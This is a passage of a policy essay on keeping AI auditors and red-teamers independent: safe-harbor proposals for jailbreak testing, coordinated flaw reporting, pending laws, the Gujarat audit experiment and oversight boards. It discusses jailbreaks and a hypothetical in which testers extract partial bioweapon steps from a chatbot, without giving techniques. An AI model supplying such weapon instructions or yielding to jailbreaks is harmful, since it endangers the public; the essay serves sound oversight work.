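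The directive restricted access by nationality, so on its face it applied to a British tester in San Francisco as well as one in London. It would have stopped the auditor on a work visa from sending any of the 5,000 prompts to Fable 5. After Anthropic suspended access for everyone, the auditor's American colleague could not send them either. Projects that had just begun would have lost the model, although few could have got far in a few days.

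The government cited national security for the order, which Anthropic believed came from research that claimed to have found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The company said it had examined a demonstration, which turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could find without any workaround. It denied that anyone had found a universal jailbreak, one that works on nearly every kind of request.

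Two days after the announcement, 54 security professionals, including Alex Stamos, founder of the Stanford Internet Observatory, asked the government to lift the ban. They conceded that the models were good at finding flaws and turning them into attacks, but said that other models, including Chinese ones, could do the same. They argued that cutting off the best tools would therefore hurt the people who defend computers. They also asked for an open and scientific process for assessing AI risks. Many of them worked for companies that had reason to want the models back, but the government could have tested their claim about Chinese models.

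The order covered every foreign user, so it would be wrong to call it retaliation against testers. Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court at the time, which is a reason to ask whether officials wanted to punish the company, but a dispute with one part of the government doesn't prove the motive of another. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* that by July the administration was deciding which companies could use new models from OpenAI as well as Anthropic. That fits a broad policy of control better than a grudge against one developer.

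The order may still discourage testing. If Anthropic was right about what prompted it, one research finding led to a shutdown in which the company lost its newest products and other researchers lost their access. Developers would then have a stronger reason to keep outsiders from publishing jailbreaks, and a researcher who finds one might hesitate to announce it.

### How the need for future access softens reports

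An evaluator can soften a report even if no one has threatened them. Suppose an evaluator expects to carry out ten more reviews of a company, and thinks that one harsh sentence would raise the chance of losing that work by 5 percentage points. On average, including the sentence would lose them half a review. The evaluator will still publish evidence of a serious danger, which matters much more than that, but may leave out a minor criticism that the company could dispute. The company has done nothing wrong, and may not know that the evaluator made this calculation.

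METR's description of its 2026 assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI fits this pattern. METR said that, besides omitting the unflattering claims, it let companies leave the project silently, partly because it needed good relationships, and that it set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. It also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies on safety, which makes the assessment less useful to customers and regulators who want to know which of the four developers was the most careful.

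METR showed the companies a draft a week before publication and made small changes in response, but said it stood by its conclusions. Checking facts with the subject of a report is good practice, and METR deserves credit for disclosing all this. But in the disclosure METR is judging its own behaviour. Although it can list the claims it decided to drop, it can't list any that its staff never thought of because they liked the people they were assessing.

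Uninvited researchers adjust their work too. Longpre and colleagues describe researchers who chose milder attacks over more dangerous ones, or tested text instead of potentially more offensive images. Some shared their results only with close contacts. Others used a method only after seeing that the first people to try it went unpunished. These reports come from informal discussions, so they show that the problem exists but not how large it is.

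Adan and colleagues studied the same dependence in twelve African evaluation projects and three international joint tests. Evaluators who designed a test but did not control the computing or model access it needed had at most partial independence. This is partly true by definition, because the paper counts the ability to keep testing without a provider's approval as part of independence. The result shows which evaluators could have come under pressure, but it doesn't show whether any of them changed a finding.

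A better test would compare reports on the same model from evaluators who need the developer's permission and from people who don't. That comparison would still be flawed because evaluators inside a company see evidence that outsiders can't. In October 2026, such evidence made METR more critical of Anthropic's monitoring. Access could therefore soften insiders' reports even if those reports were harsher than outsiders' reports.

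## Safe harbors for testing AI systems

Testers who depend on a developer's goodwill would have less reason to hold back if the developer promised beforehand not to sue them (a legal safe harbor) or close their accounts (a technical safe harbor). Many software companies make the legal promise to security researchers. Since 2024, researchers have tried to extend it to people who test AI models for harmful or biased answers, and to add a promise not to close their accounts.

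### The two promises proposed in 2024

Longpre and colleagues, whose paper described Midjourney's bans, also drafted wording that companies could adopt. More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the idea (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, 2025).

Under the legal promise, a company would not take or threaten legal action against anyone who tests its model in good faith and follows its disclosure policy. As in a security disclosure policy, the promise would cover claims under the CFAA, Section 1201 and the terms of service. If someone else sued a researcher, the company would make it known that the research was done in good faith. The promise would cover research into any behaviour of the system, including answers that the company's usage policy prohibits. For example, a researcher could ask for poison recipes to see whether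 the model supplies them.

The technical promise is weaker, because a company would only have to make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise researchers' accounts. An absolute promise would be hard to keep, since automated filters can suspend an account before any employee reviews it. The company would also promise not to restrict research because it conflicts with the company's interests. It would offer an access programme with independent and timely review, let researchers appeal against suspensions, and restore any account it found it had penalised for good-faith research.

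In return for the safe harbor, researchers would test only the systems the policy covers. They would also accept the same duties as security researchers, including waiting, usually 90 days, before publishing the details of a flaw.

Longpre and colleagues' most important condition for the legal promise is that the company must not be the only judge of good faith. They would have researchers judged by their conduct rather than by who they are, an idea from the safe harbor that Alex Abdo and others proposed for social media research. Researchers accused of bad faith could justify their conduct in court afterwards. Judging conduct suits the two auditors with 5,000 prompts, who may have no university to support them, but they would still have to pay a lawyer to prove that they had followed the rules.

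### Letting someone else approve or restore access

Longpre and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce a developer's control over researchers' accounts. In one, the developer gives access keys to a university or nonprofit, which decides which researchers may use them. The developer can trace prompts to the organisation, which is responsible for any misuse. Meta had already worked with the University of Michigan in a similar way for research on Meta users' data. To help choose the organisations, the paper proposes the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US government programme that gives researchers computing power and data.

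A developer that let outsiders choose its users could still watch the traffic and cancel an organisation's keys after misuse, so it would lose much less control than it might fear. The university may be harder to persuade, because its lawyers would have to accept responsibility for other people's prompts about explosives. The paper also acknowledges that a company could choose very few partners or leave out the more critical ones.

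The other approach requires researchers to register before they start, on a form that lists their names, account key, affiliation, timetable and the sensitive topics they plan to test. When a filter flags an account, the company checks whether it belongs to a registered project and can suspend it if not. For a registered project, the company checks whether the researcher works with a recognised institution, has kept to the plan in their prompts, and has broken any disclosure rules. It can still suspend the account if it has concerns, but it must then contact the project's supervisor and explain why. The researcher can appeal, ideally to an impartial reviewer who follows published criteria and a fair deadline, such as 30 days.

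The two auditors might fail the question about institutions however carefully they worked. Klyman and colleagues likewise offer the technical promise only to "vetted researchers". This conflicts with the principle of judging conduct instead of credentials, and it would leave many independent testers protected from lawsuits but not from bans. A nonprofit could help by vouching for them.

The restriction exists because attackers can pose as researchers. Longpre and colleagues reply that the protections apply only to people who follow the rules, which someone can check afterwards. That is a good answer for the legal promise, since a criminal who wants a poison recipe is unlikely to worry about breach of contract. But it works poorly for the technical promise, because a company can't take back a dangerous answer once it learns that the user lied about being a researcher.

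Registration reduces the problem. Suppose a filter flags 10,000 accounts in a month. Of these, 200 claim to belong to a registered project, and 50 of those claims are genuine. At 20 minutes each, the company can check the 200 in about 67 hours, compared with more than 3,300 hours for all 10,000. The 150 impostors also had to give a name and a supervisor the company can phone. A well-funded attacker could invent both, so it is reasonable to vet testers before they begin work on the most dangerous topics, such as biological weapons.

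### What the 2025 work on reporting flaws added

The 2024 proposal left open where researchers should send their findings. A jailbreak that works on one company's model often works on others, so reporting it to one developer may leave the rest exposed. In 2025, Longpre and 33 co-authors proposed a shared reporting system, which Longpre and Appel (2025) summarise in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*.

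Testers would fill in a standard form that identifies the system, describes the flaw and how to reproduce it, and lists the policies the flaw violates. For harmful answers, they would also state how often relevant prompts produce them. The two auditors would report their 8 percent figure on this form and explain how they chose the prompts, and the company could check the figure before any public dispute about it. Companies would accept anonymous reports and pay bounties for flaws unrelated to security.

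A Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to every affected developer, app maker and government agency, and eventually to the public. For sensitive flaws, the center would set the waiting period before publication and handle companies' requests for more time. A company could then no longer delay publication indefinitely by saying it was still working on a fix.

The group also made the legal promise more favourable to testers. In the 2024 version, a researcher had to be able to justify the work afterwards. Longpre and Appel say that a company should not take legal action unless there is evidence that the researcher broke its rules. A tester who can't afford a lawyer is much better off if the company has to produce evidence first.

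A working demonstration of the system, FLARE-AI, appeared in July 2026. Testers must complete six fields and can fill in up to 30, and the system prepares one report for all the affected organisations. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) write in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly. FLARE-AI does not accept sexual images of children, which are illegal to possess, and directs people who find them to the authorities. It doesn't protect anyone from a lawsuit, but a tester who has filed a dated report with an outside body has some evidence of good faith.

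### HackerOne's 2026 framework

HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes for other companies, announced the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor on 20 January 2026 (HackerOne, 2026). It turns the legal promise into standard text that HackerOne's customers can adopt.

In HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, an adopting company declares that good-faith AI research is "authorized activity that is protected from adversarial legal action by us". The company promises to exempt the research from conflicting terms of service and usage policies "on a limited basis", and not to sue or report researchers, even if they bypass technical protections on the AI system. If someone else takes legal action, the company will make it known that the research was in good faith, provided the researcher asks and the company has the information.

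Good-faith research means testing for a "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome" in a way designed to avoid harm, with the main aim of making the system or its users safer. This definition is broad enough to cover studies of dangerous answers and probably studies of biased ones. HackerOne gives examples of conduct that may fall outside it: withholding findings unless the company pays, doing unnecessary damage, taking sensitive data, and copying the system to build a competing product.

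It is hard to tell how many companies have adopted the text. HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor for security research by default in new programmes, but customers have to opt in to the AI version. Those that do get a badge on their programme page. HackerOne's guide names General Motors, John Deere, the US Postal Service and the UK Ministry of Defence as organisations that offer a safe harbor for security research, but names no adopter of the AI version. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* names no adopter either, and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic did not respond to CyberScoop's questions.

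The statement contains no promise about accounts. An exemption from the usage policy gives a suspended researcher an argument for getting an account back, but no deadline and no one to appeal to. The statement also doesn't include a right to publish. It covers only research reported while the programme is active, so a tester who starts in May and reports in June may have no protection if the company ends the programme in between. HackerOne advises companies not to decide on their own what counts as good faith, and not to withdraw protection retroactively, but it tells the two sides to settle disagreements using best practices and names no arbiter.

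A company's safe harbor also doesn't bind other companies. If auditors test an airline's chatbot that runs on a developer's model, the airline's promise doesn't stop the developer from suing them or closing their accounts with the developer. GitHub, the software-hosting company, partly addresses this problem in its bug bounty terms. It shares the substance of a report with an affected third party only after that party commits not to take legal action against the researcher, and it doesn't reveal the researcher's identity without written permission. An AI company could do the same when a flaw involves its suppliers.

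### A policy, a contract, official guidance or a statute

A company can publish or change a safe harbor policy quickly. Even a revocable policy protects past work fairly well, because the company would probably have trouble suing over tests it had publicly authorised at the time. It gives much less security to someone planning a two-year study, since the company could withdraw it before the study ends. A customer that adopts HackerOne's AI safe harbor text has to ask HackerOne to disable it, which makes withdrawal slightly harder.

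A contract lasts for an agreed term, and a tester can sue if the company breaks it. It can also name an arbitrator and set who pays legal fees. But the company chooses whom to sign with and usually wants something in return, often confidentiality. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) describes the bounty programmes that OpenAI and Anthropic run for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Participants must sign a confidentiality agreement, and Anthropic's requires them to get the company's consent before disclosing even jailbreaks it has already fixed. A researcher who signs may be safer from a lawsuit over the testing but, like Betty Dong, needs the sponsor's permission to publish.

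Anthropic has shown it can manage without such an agreement. After the US government's order over Fable 5, it opened a separate, unpaid programme for jailbreaks that could help with cyberattacks. Anyone can report a jailbreak without signing anything, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference between the programmes better than the severity of the risk does. Biological instructions are more dangerous to publish than many hacking techniques, which is a reason to keep the instructions secret but not to hide the fact that a safeguard failed.

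Official guidance describes how an agency will use its own powers, but it doesn't stop a company from suing researchers or closing their accounts. One example is the Justice Department's 2022 policy on security research. HackerOne asked the department to explain how the policy applies to AI, and HackerOne's chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that it "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

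A statute could do both, and it would bind companies that would never volunteer. Klyman and colleagues want legislators to require safe harbors if companies don't adopt them. But legislators might protect too few people, as the British government's plans would.

### Laws and bills in the UK, the US and the EU

In May 2026 the British government announced that it would amend the Computer Misuse Act, its main hacking law. Sources briefed on the plans described a very narrow defence for security researchers, according to The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*. It would apply only to scanning systems connected to the internet, and researchers would have to stop as soon as they found a flaw, before confirming that it was real. Only British nationals with a particular professional accreditation would qualify, and about 300 people in an industry of nearly 70,000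 hold it. The cyber policy consultant Jen Ellis said that tying protection to credentials would "criminalise the individual, not the act".

The government worries that criminals would use a broader defence as cover. The industry replies that Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States have less restrictive laws and have reported no resulting difficulty in prosecuting criminals. The British plan would not help the two auditors, because asking a chatbot questions is not scanning. The Home Office said it was still refining the proposal, and CyberUp Campaign's *Campaign mentioned as several peers call for CMA reform in CSR Bill* reports that ministers expect to include it in a forthcoming National Security Bill.

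Several American bills would protect developers instead of testers. California's SB 813 would have given AI companies some protection from liability if they volunteered for certification by an independent body. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reports that the bill did not fully advance that year and that its backers planned to try again. A Senate bill listed in AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025) would give certain developers immunity from civil suits. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a draft from June 2026, included a part on transparency, independent verification and whistleblowers. That heading covers official verifiers and insiders but doesn't mention uninvited researchers.

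California's SB 53 protects only whistleblowers who are employees of a developer and whose work involves assessing or managing serious safety risks. They can report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. The protection is part of California's employment law, so it covers retaliation by an employer, such as firing or demotion. An uninvited researcher doesn't work for the company and usually has no inside information to report. That person needs protection from account closures and from lawsuits over the terms of service, which SB 53 doesn't provide. The EU's whistleblower directive also covers self-employed contractors, so it may help some contracted evaluators, but it still requires a working relationship.

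The closest thing to an official safe harbor for AI testing is in the EU's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies can sign it voluntarily to show they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, but Meta refused. Under the safety chapter, companies whose models could pose large-scale risks generally commit to having qualified outsiders evaluate those models before release. They also commit to giving an adequate number of independent evaluators free access after release, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough.

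Signatories also promise not to retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for their tests or for publishing the results. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse personal data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally can't delay publication by more than 30 working days. The code therefore covers accounts and publication, which HackerOne's text does not. But the promise covers only evaluators who receive access under the code, and each company writes its own selection criteria, so the two auditors would have to apply and be accepted.

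### Elements of a workable clause

These texts contain most of what a usable safe harbor needs. A clause that combined them could have seven parts:

1. **Covered people.** Anyone who tests an AI system, whatever their nationality, employer or qualifications, and anyone who funds or publishes the work. Contracted evaluators must still protect confidential information that the company gave them.
2. **Covered acts.** Using a lawfully obtained account or copy to find out whether a system gives harmful, biased or unintended results, including with prompts that the usage policy prohibits, and publishing the findings.
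3. **Disclosure duties.** Testers register their plan, report serious flaws before publishing, and wait up to 30 working days. Only an outside reviewer can extend the wait.
4. **Exclusions.** Demanding money for silence, damaging the service, taking other people's data, and publishing prompts that still produce seriously dangerous answers. Testers also may not publish any part of the instructions for a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon unless the reviewer clears it.
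5. **Burden of proof.** Once testers show that they registered and reported, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that an exclusion applies. If it penalised them for some other reason, it must prove that too.
6. **Legal fees.** A company that sues over protected work and loses pays the testers' lawyers.
7. **Account restoration.** A company can suspend an account immediately to prevent harm. It must give its reasons within two working days and decide within ten. Testers can then appeal to the outside reviewer, who has 30 days and can order the company to restore the account, with access to the same version of the model if the company still runs it.

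The burden of proof is similar to the one in SB 53. Under that law, an employee must show that whistleblowing contributed to a punishment, and the employer must then prove that it would have punished the employee anyway. Shifting the burden matters because companies hold most of the evidence about why they closed an account. The fee rule follows state anti-SLAPP laws, and only Congress could extend it to federal claims.

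The clause leaves a developer in control of its system in an emergency. The company can still suspend an account, limit its traffic and change the model. It only has to explain the suspension and accept an outside reviewer's decision about whether it should continue. Developers have more reason to worry about who the reviewer is, since a careless one could restore a dangerous account. The reviewer should therefore have relevant expertise and no financial tie to either side.

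A company could adopt the clause without waiting for a legislature by publishing it as a standing offer. Anyone who registered a project and followed the rules would then have the security of a contract with the company, without needing an invitation or having to negotiate. The company could withdraw the offer from newcomers, but not from people who had already started.

### Applying the clause to the two-person test

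The two auditors register their ten topics and their account. After 3,000 prompts, a filter suspends them. The company finds their registration and sees that the prompts match the plan. It has ten working days to decide whether to restore their access, and if it refuses, the auditors can take the matter to the reviewer. They lose a few weeks at worst, and then finish the remaining four topics on the same model, if the company still runs it.

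The auditors report their results, and the company has 30 working days to fix what it can. Afterwards they publish the 8 percent figure, the results for each topic and the prompts that no longer work. They give the reviewer the rest, so that someone other than the company can check their count.

If the company sues the auditors for breaking its terms of service, it has to prove that an exclusion applies. It can't, so it has to pay their legal fees. The safe harbor clause doesn't protect the auditors from a libel claim over a miscounted total or a subpoena in someone else's lawsuit.

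### When the testers obtain biological instructions

Suppose the auditors also register biological weapons as a topic, and an expert vets them first. The chatbot gives them twelve steps for making a virus spread more easily. They report it and get no useful answer. This is plausible, because Barton-Cooper says he sent xAI evidence in October 2025 that its model would explain how to build a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. After 30 working days, the auditors publish three of the twelve steps to prove the danger is real.

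The clause protects the test itself, but the auditors should have stopped once they had one answer that an expert could assess. Anthropic's disclosure policy for ordinary security research limits testers to what is "minimally required" to show that a flaw exists, and the same limit makes sense here. If the auditors had kept asking until the instructions were complete and easy to follow, they would have created the hazard they were testing for.

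The safe harbor does not cover publishing the three steps unless the reviewer cleared them. The two auditors have no specialist training, so they can't reliably tell which step in a protocol is the difficult one, even if all three are in textbooks, as they might say. A fixed rule against publishing any part is therefore better than leaving the decision to them, although it will sometimes suppress harmless text.

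The penalty should match what the tester did wrong. The company could close the tester's account and sue over the three steps, and it would not have to pay the tester's lawyers if the exclusion applies. It should not be able to reopen the question of whether the testing was legal or punish the tester for the results on the other ten topics. Otherwise, one bad decision at the end of a project would remove the protection from months of careful work, and testers would have less reason to report anything.

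The auditors could have made their case without the steps by publishing the model's name, the dates of their report, the fact that the company hadn't replied, and a biologist's opinion that the answer was dangerous. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose letting testers describe their findings in general terms after a fix or a reasonable wait, while keeping harmful outputs and full prompts secret. Under their proposal, testers could also tell governments and other affected developers.

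Even that statement could tell an attacker which chatbot to try. The counterargument is that attackers are already looking for flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking. Research by one of them found tens to hundreds of jailbreaks that worked across many harmful topics in two of four leading models. This is a convincing reason to reveal that a safeguard has failed, since customers and governments need to know, but not how to bypass it. If the company hasn't fixed the flaw when the wait ends, the auditors should ask the reviewer whether an announcement would do more harm than a further delay.

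No company can promise the auditors that a government won't act against them. Longpre and colleagues note that creating some kinds of material is a crime whatever the purpose, and recommend official guidance or legislation for people who test whether models can produce it. In November 2025, the British government announced a change in the law to let authorised AI developers and child-safety organisations test whether models can produce sexual images of children. A similar law for biological testing could protect the auditors from prosecution, but it would also have to address immigration to help the auditor on a work visa.

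## Institutions that could keep AI auditors independent

A safe harbor can stop a developer from punishing auditors, but someone still has to choose the auditors, pay them, give them access and hire a lawyer if they need one. The developer largely controls selection, payment and access for contracted evaluators, and auditors of every kind mostly have to find their own lawyers. Other industries divide these jobs differently, and in one of them researchers used a randomized experiment to test whether the division matters.

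### Pollution audits in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year study with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants with high pollution potential had needed to hire and pay a private firm to audit them every year. The regulator certified the auditors, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and auditors who filed false reports could lose their certification. But plants paid only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, much less than it cost to take the measurements properly, so some auditors were probably making up their readings.

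The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers chose 233 of them at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system made four changes:

- **Assignment.** The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- **Pay.** Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
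- **Back-checks.** Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Accuracy bonuses.** In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees an audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the researchers also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors there had falsely reported 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit. The auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the researchers found that 59 percent did. Most of the auditors' particle readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

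The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly on the plants that did not pay them, so the improvement didn't come only from better firms joining the new system. Pollution also fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how widely the readings vary, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. Those plants had reason to fear an honest report because the regulator could cut off their water and electricity, and had done so to about a tenth of plants the year before.

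Because the researchers made the changes together, they can't say how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on one another. An auditor known for leniency would still win business without random assignment, and a plant could bribe its assigned auditor if there were no back-checks. They also warn that the results may not hold in other industries.

### Would it work for AI?

The Gujarat experiment is strong evidence against relying on auditors' good character, since the same firms behaved differently depending on who hired them. But money isn't the main pressure on every AI auditor. METR depended on Anthropic for access but took no payment for its autumn 2026 study, so paying it from a central pool would have changed little. Plants in Gujarat could not turn away their assigned auditor. An AI version would need the same rule, backed by a legal right of entry.

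Random assignment also needs enough auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while OpenAI named four outside groups for its embedded assessments, and these groups have different skills. A lottery could send experts in biological weapons to examine a company's computer security. It would be better to draw a lead auditor at random from a short list of qualified organisations and let that organisation hire specialists. With four developers and four lead auditors, any given pair would be matched about one year in four, so they would get to know each other, but the developer still couldn't choose the friendliest auditor.

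Back-checks would work for some AI findings. A second team could rerun a sample of the auditor's prompts on the same version of the model and compare the failure rates, which would expose invented or carelessly counted results. A rerun couldn't check a judgment that the risk of catastrophe is low. Bonuses for agreeing with the second team could do harm, because an auditor who found a flaw that the second team missed would look inaccurate. A flat fee seems safer for AI audits.

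The researchers raised the money for Gujarat's central pool themselves. A permanent pool would probably need a compulsory fee from developers, and a government that disliked the auditors could leave the money unspent or keep critics off the short list. Such interference would still be possible, but easier to prove, if a trustee outside the government held the fees and whoever ran the lottery published its results and the reasons for excluding anyone.

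### Four levels of audit

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show readers how much confidence an audit deserves. The levels depend on how long the auditors stay, what they can see and how much they have to rely on the company's own claims. Brundage and colleagues describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

| Level | Typical length | What auditors could detect | Estimated cost |
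|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months | Carelessness, and favourable results picked from a larger set | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception by a company with ample resources | Several million dollars a year |

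The paper recommends the first level as a minimum for advanced AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It treats the third and fourth as research goals. At the second level, auditors repeat some of the company's own tests, interview staff from several departments and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. Two such audits a year at each of four developers would cost at least $8 million, which is a lot for a nonprofit evaluator but very little for the developers.

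Brundage and colleagues require payment from someone other than the audited company only at level three and above. Audits of plants in Gujarat are a reason to start earlier. They involved three visits of about a day each, far less than a level-one AI audit, and auditors paid by the plants still falsified them. Brundage and colleagues accept that banning payment by results isn't enough, because an auditor may hope to be hired again, and they call for progress by the end of 2026 on other ways to pay auditors. They also suggest limiting the share of an auditor's income that comes from one client. Other professions often set this limit at 10 or 15 percent. An audit firm that earned all its income equally from four developers would get 25 percent from each, so it would need other customers or a higher limit.

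Several of the paper's other proposals would make retaliation harder:

- Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor.
- If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would draw an unfavourable conclusion from the refusal.
- Arbitrators would settle disputes over access and redactions, so the company could not simply wait the auditor out.
- Developers would publicly promise not to retaliate, and safe harbors would cover both lawsuits and account closures.

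The paper recommends legal protection only for auditors who follow established good practice. With complete immunity, if a careless audit helped a dangerous model reach the public and the developer wasn't liable either, the victims would have nobody to sue. But the authors also worry that small audit firms will turn down the riskiest systems if one lawsuit could ruin them. Some of the authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could win much of the work the paper recommends.

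### The accounting board that Congress nearly abolished

Brundage and colleagues also want a nonprofit board to inspect the auditors. It would set standards, license auditors, repeat some of their work, and fine or expel those who audited badly. The main model for the board is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees the firms that audit companies listed on US stock markets.

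Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002, after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. Listed companies and brokers fund it through compulsory fees, so it doesn't have to ask Congress for money every year. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, appoints its members and approves its budget and rules.

In the spring of 2025, House Republicans put a section in that year's main tax and spending bill to abolish the board and give its work to the SEC. Supporters said the two bodies duplicated each other, a reasonable argument because the SEC already supervised the board closely. The House passed the bill in May by 215 votes to 214. In June the Senate's parliamentarian, who advises on procedure, concluded that the section did not qualify for the special process that lets budget bills pass with a simple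 majority. Senators dropped the section, so the board survived for a procedural reason unrelated to the value of independent inspection.

In July the SEC's new chairman, Paul Atkins, asked the board's chair, Erica Williams, to resign, and she left that month. The original law had let the SEC remove members only for good cause, but the Supreme Court struck down that protection in *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010). Both events show that a government can try to close such a board or replace its leaders even when the board has its own income, though neither looks like punishment for a particular inspection.

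An AI board would be at least as exposed. Brundage and colleagues suggest that several governments appoint and remove its members, and that it raise money from varied sources. If Congress then withdrew its recognition, the board could go on licensing auditors for other countries. But American officials have called a European fine on X an attack on the American people, and they would be unlikely to welcome foreign appointees overseeing audits of American companies. It may be more realistic to make sure that the board's standards can stay in use without it. The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluators, has already published a standard called AEF-1 that covers issues such as access and conflicts of interest. Developers, insurers and customers could keep writing it into their contracts whatever happened to the board.

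### Terms for auditors who work inside a company

Charnock and colleagues recommend that contracts for embedded evaluators give them the same access as employees who do similar work, such as the developer's own risk assessors. Evaluators could ask for anything else they needed, and the developer would have to give a specific reason for refusing.

Such a rule would have helped when METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, visited OpenAI in the summer of 2026 to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI extended the visit from two days to six so the evaluators could follow up on questions. But they couldn't question the model involved or directly access relevant data from OpenAI's systems. Under the proposed terms, OpenAI would at least have had to explain any refusal, and the evaluators could have reported that explanation.

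Evaluators would use company laptops that log their activity, and would face limits on what they could take away. These precautions make sense because a competitor or a thief would want what the evaluators learn. But the company could also use the logs to see which problems an evaluator was pursuing and which employees had been talking to the evaluator. Evaluators whose notes exist only on the company's computers would also lose their evidence if they lost access just before publication. The paper mentions escrow, in which a third party keeps the notes, as one option. This seems the best choice when retaliation is a concern, because the company could stop the notes from leaking but couldn't take them back.

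The contract should also bar the developer from suing over good-faith work within the agreed scope, and should preserve evaluators' rights as whistleblowers. The paper's proposals offer less protection when other people sue. A US court once ordered Capital One, a bank, to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. A family suing the developer could likewise obtain an evaluator's records. Charnock and colleagues propose that the evaluator warn the developer about such a demand, where the law permits, and ask the court to keep sensitive material confidential. They acknowledge that a voluntary system puts cooperative companies at a disadvantage, because a developer that refuses evaluators creates no such records. This disadvantage is a good argument for making audits compulsory.

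The main danger of a long stay is capture, in which inspectors come to share the interests of the company they inspect. The paper still favors a continuous presence, because AI systems change quickly and visits every few months would miss a lot. To reduce the danger, evaluators could rotate between companies, disclose their personal and financial ties, and wait before taking a job with a developer they had assessed. Some senior US bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. Rotation is hard when so few people are qualified, so it would be easier to have colleagues who never work at the company review the findings. These colleagues could also read the claims that the embedded staff cut, to check for the kind of softening METR has acknowledged.

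A contract can't make a developer renew it, but a long notice period and a duty to publish the reason for ending it early would make removing a critic more embarrassing. A contract also doesn't bind the government. When the White House asked developers in September 2026 to delay the UK institute's tests, an agreement between the institute and Anthropic could not have guaranteed that the tests would go ahead on schedule.

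### Government inspectors and private auditors

A government can place its own inspectors inside a company and give them a legal right to stay. Charnock and colleagues note that the US nuclear regulator keeps at least two resident inspectors at each power plant, and that bank supervisors work permanently at the largest banks. A plant's owner can't respond to a bad report by declining to renew the inspectors' contract. The newsletter *Transformer* reports in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) that the draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, though most of its measures wouldn't take effect for 18 months.

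A developer would also find it very hard to sue government inspectors. When someone sues a federal employee for damages over work done as part of the job, the US government normally replaces the employee as the defendant. The government hasn't agreed to be sued for libel, while a small audit firm would have to defend itself against such a suit.

The greater threat to government inspectors is their own employer. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties. An inspector punished for an unwelcome report would therefore have no ordinary free-speech claim, though civil-service or whistleblower laws might help. A private auditor punished by the government for the same report would have a free-speech claim, like the one Media Matters brought against the Federal Trade Commission.

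Auditors' independence from government would matter if an administration wanted to protect a favoured company or deny that a technology was dangerous. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after a weak jobs report and said the figures were rigged. A government can also change what inspectors look for. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and gave it a new mission with more emphasis on helping industry.

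Licensed private auditors are safer from dismissal, but a government can revoke their licences. The law creating the licences should allow the regulator to revoke one only for specified reasons and after a hearing, with a right of appeal to a court. The law could also accept licences from more than one body, so that an auditor in a dispute with one could apply to another.

For these reasons a law should ideally provide for both government inspectors and private auditors, with separate rights to enter and to publish. If the inspectors kept quiet about a problem, the private auditors could still report it. A developer that had bullied its private auditors would still face inspectors it could not remove. Two teams would cost more and take up more of the developer's time, and a hostile government could still order both out by claiming national security was at stake.

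### What the pending bills say

The proposals in Congress deal at length with examining AI companies, but there is little sign so far that they would protect the examiners.

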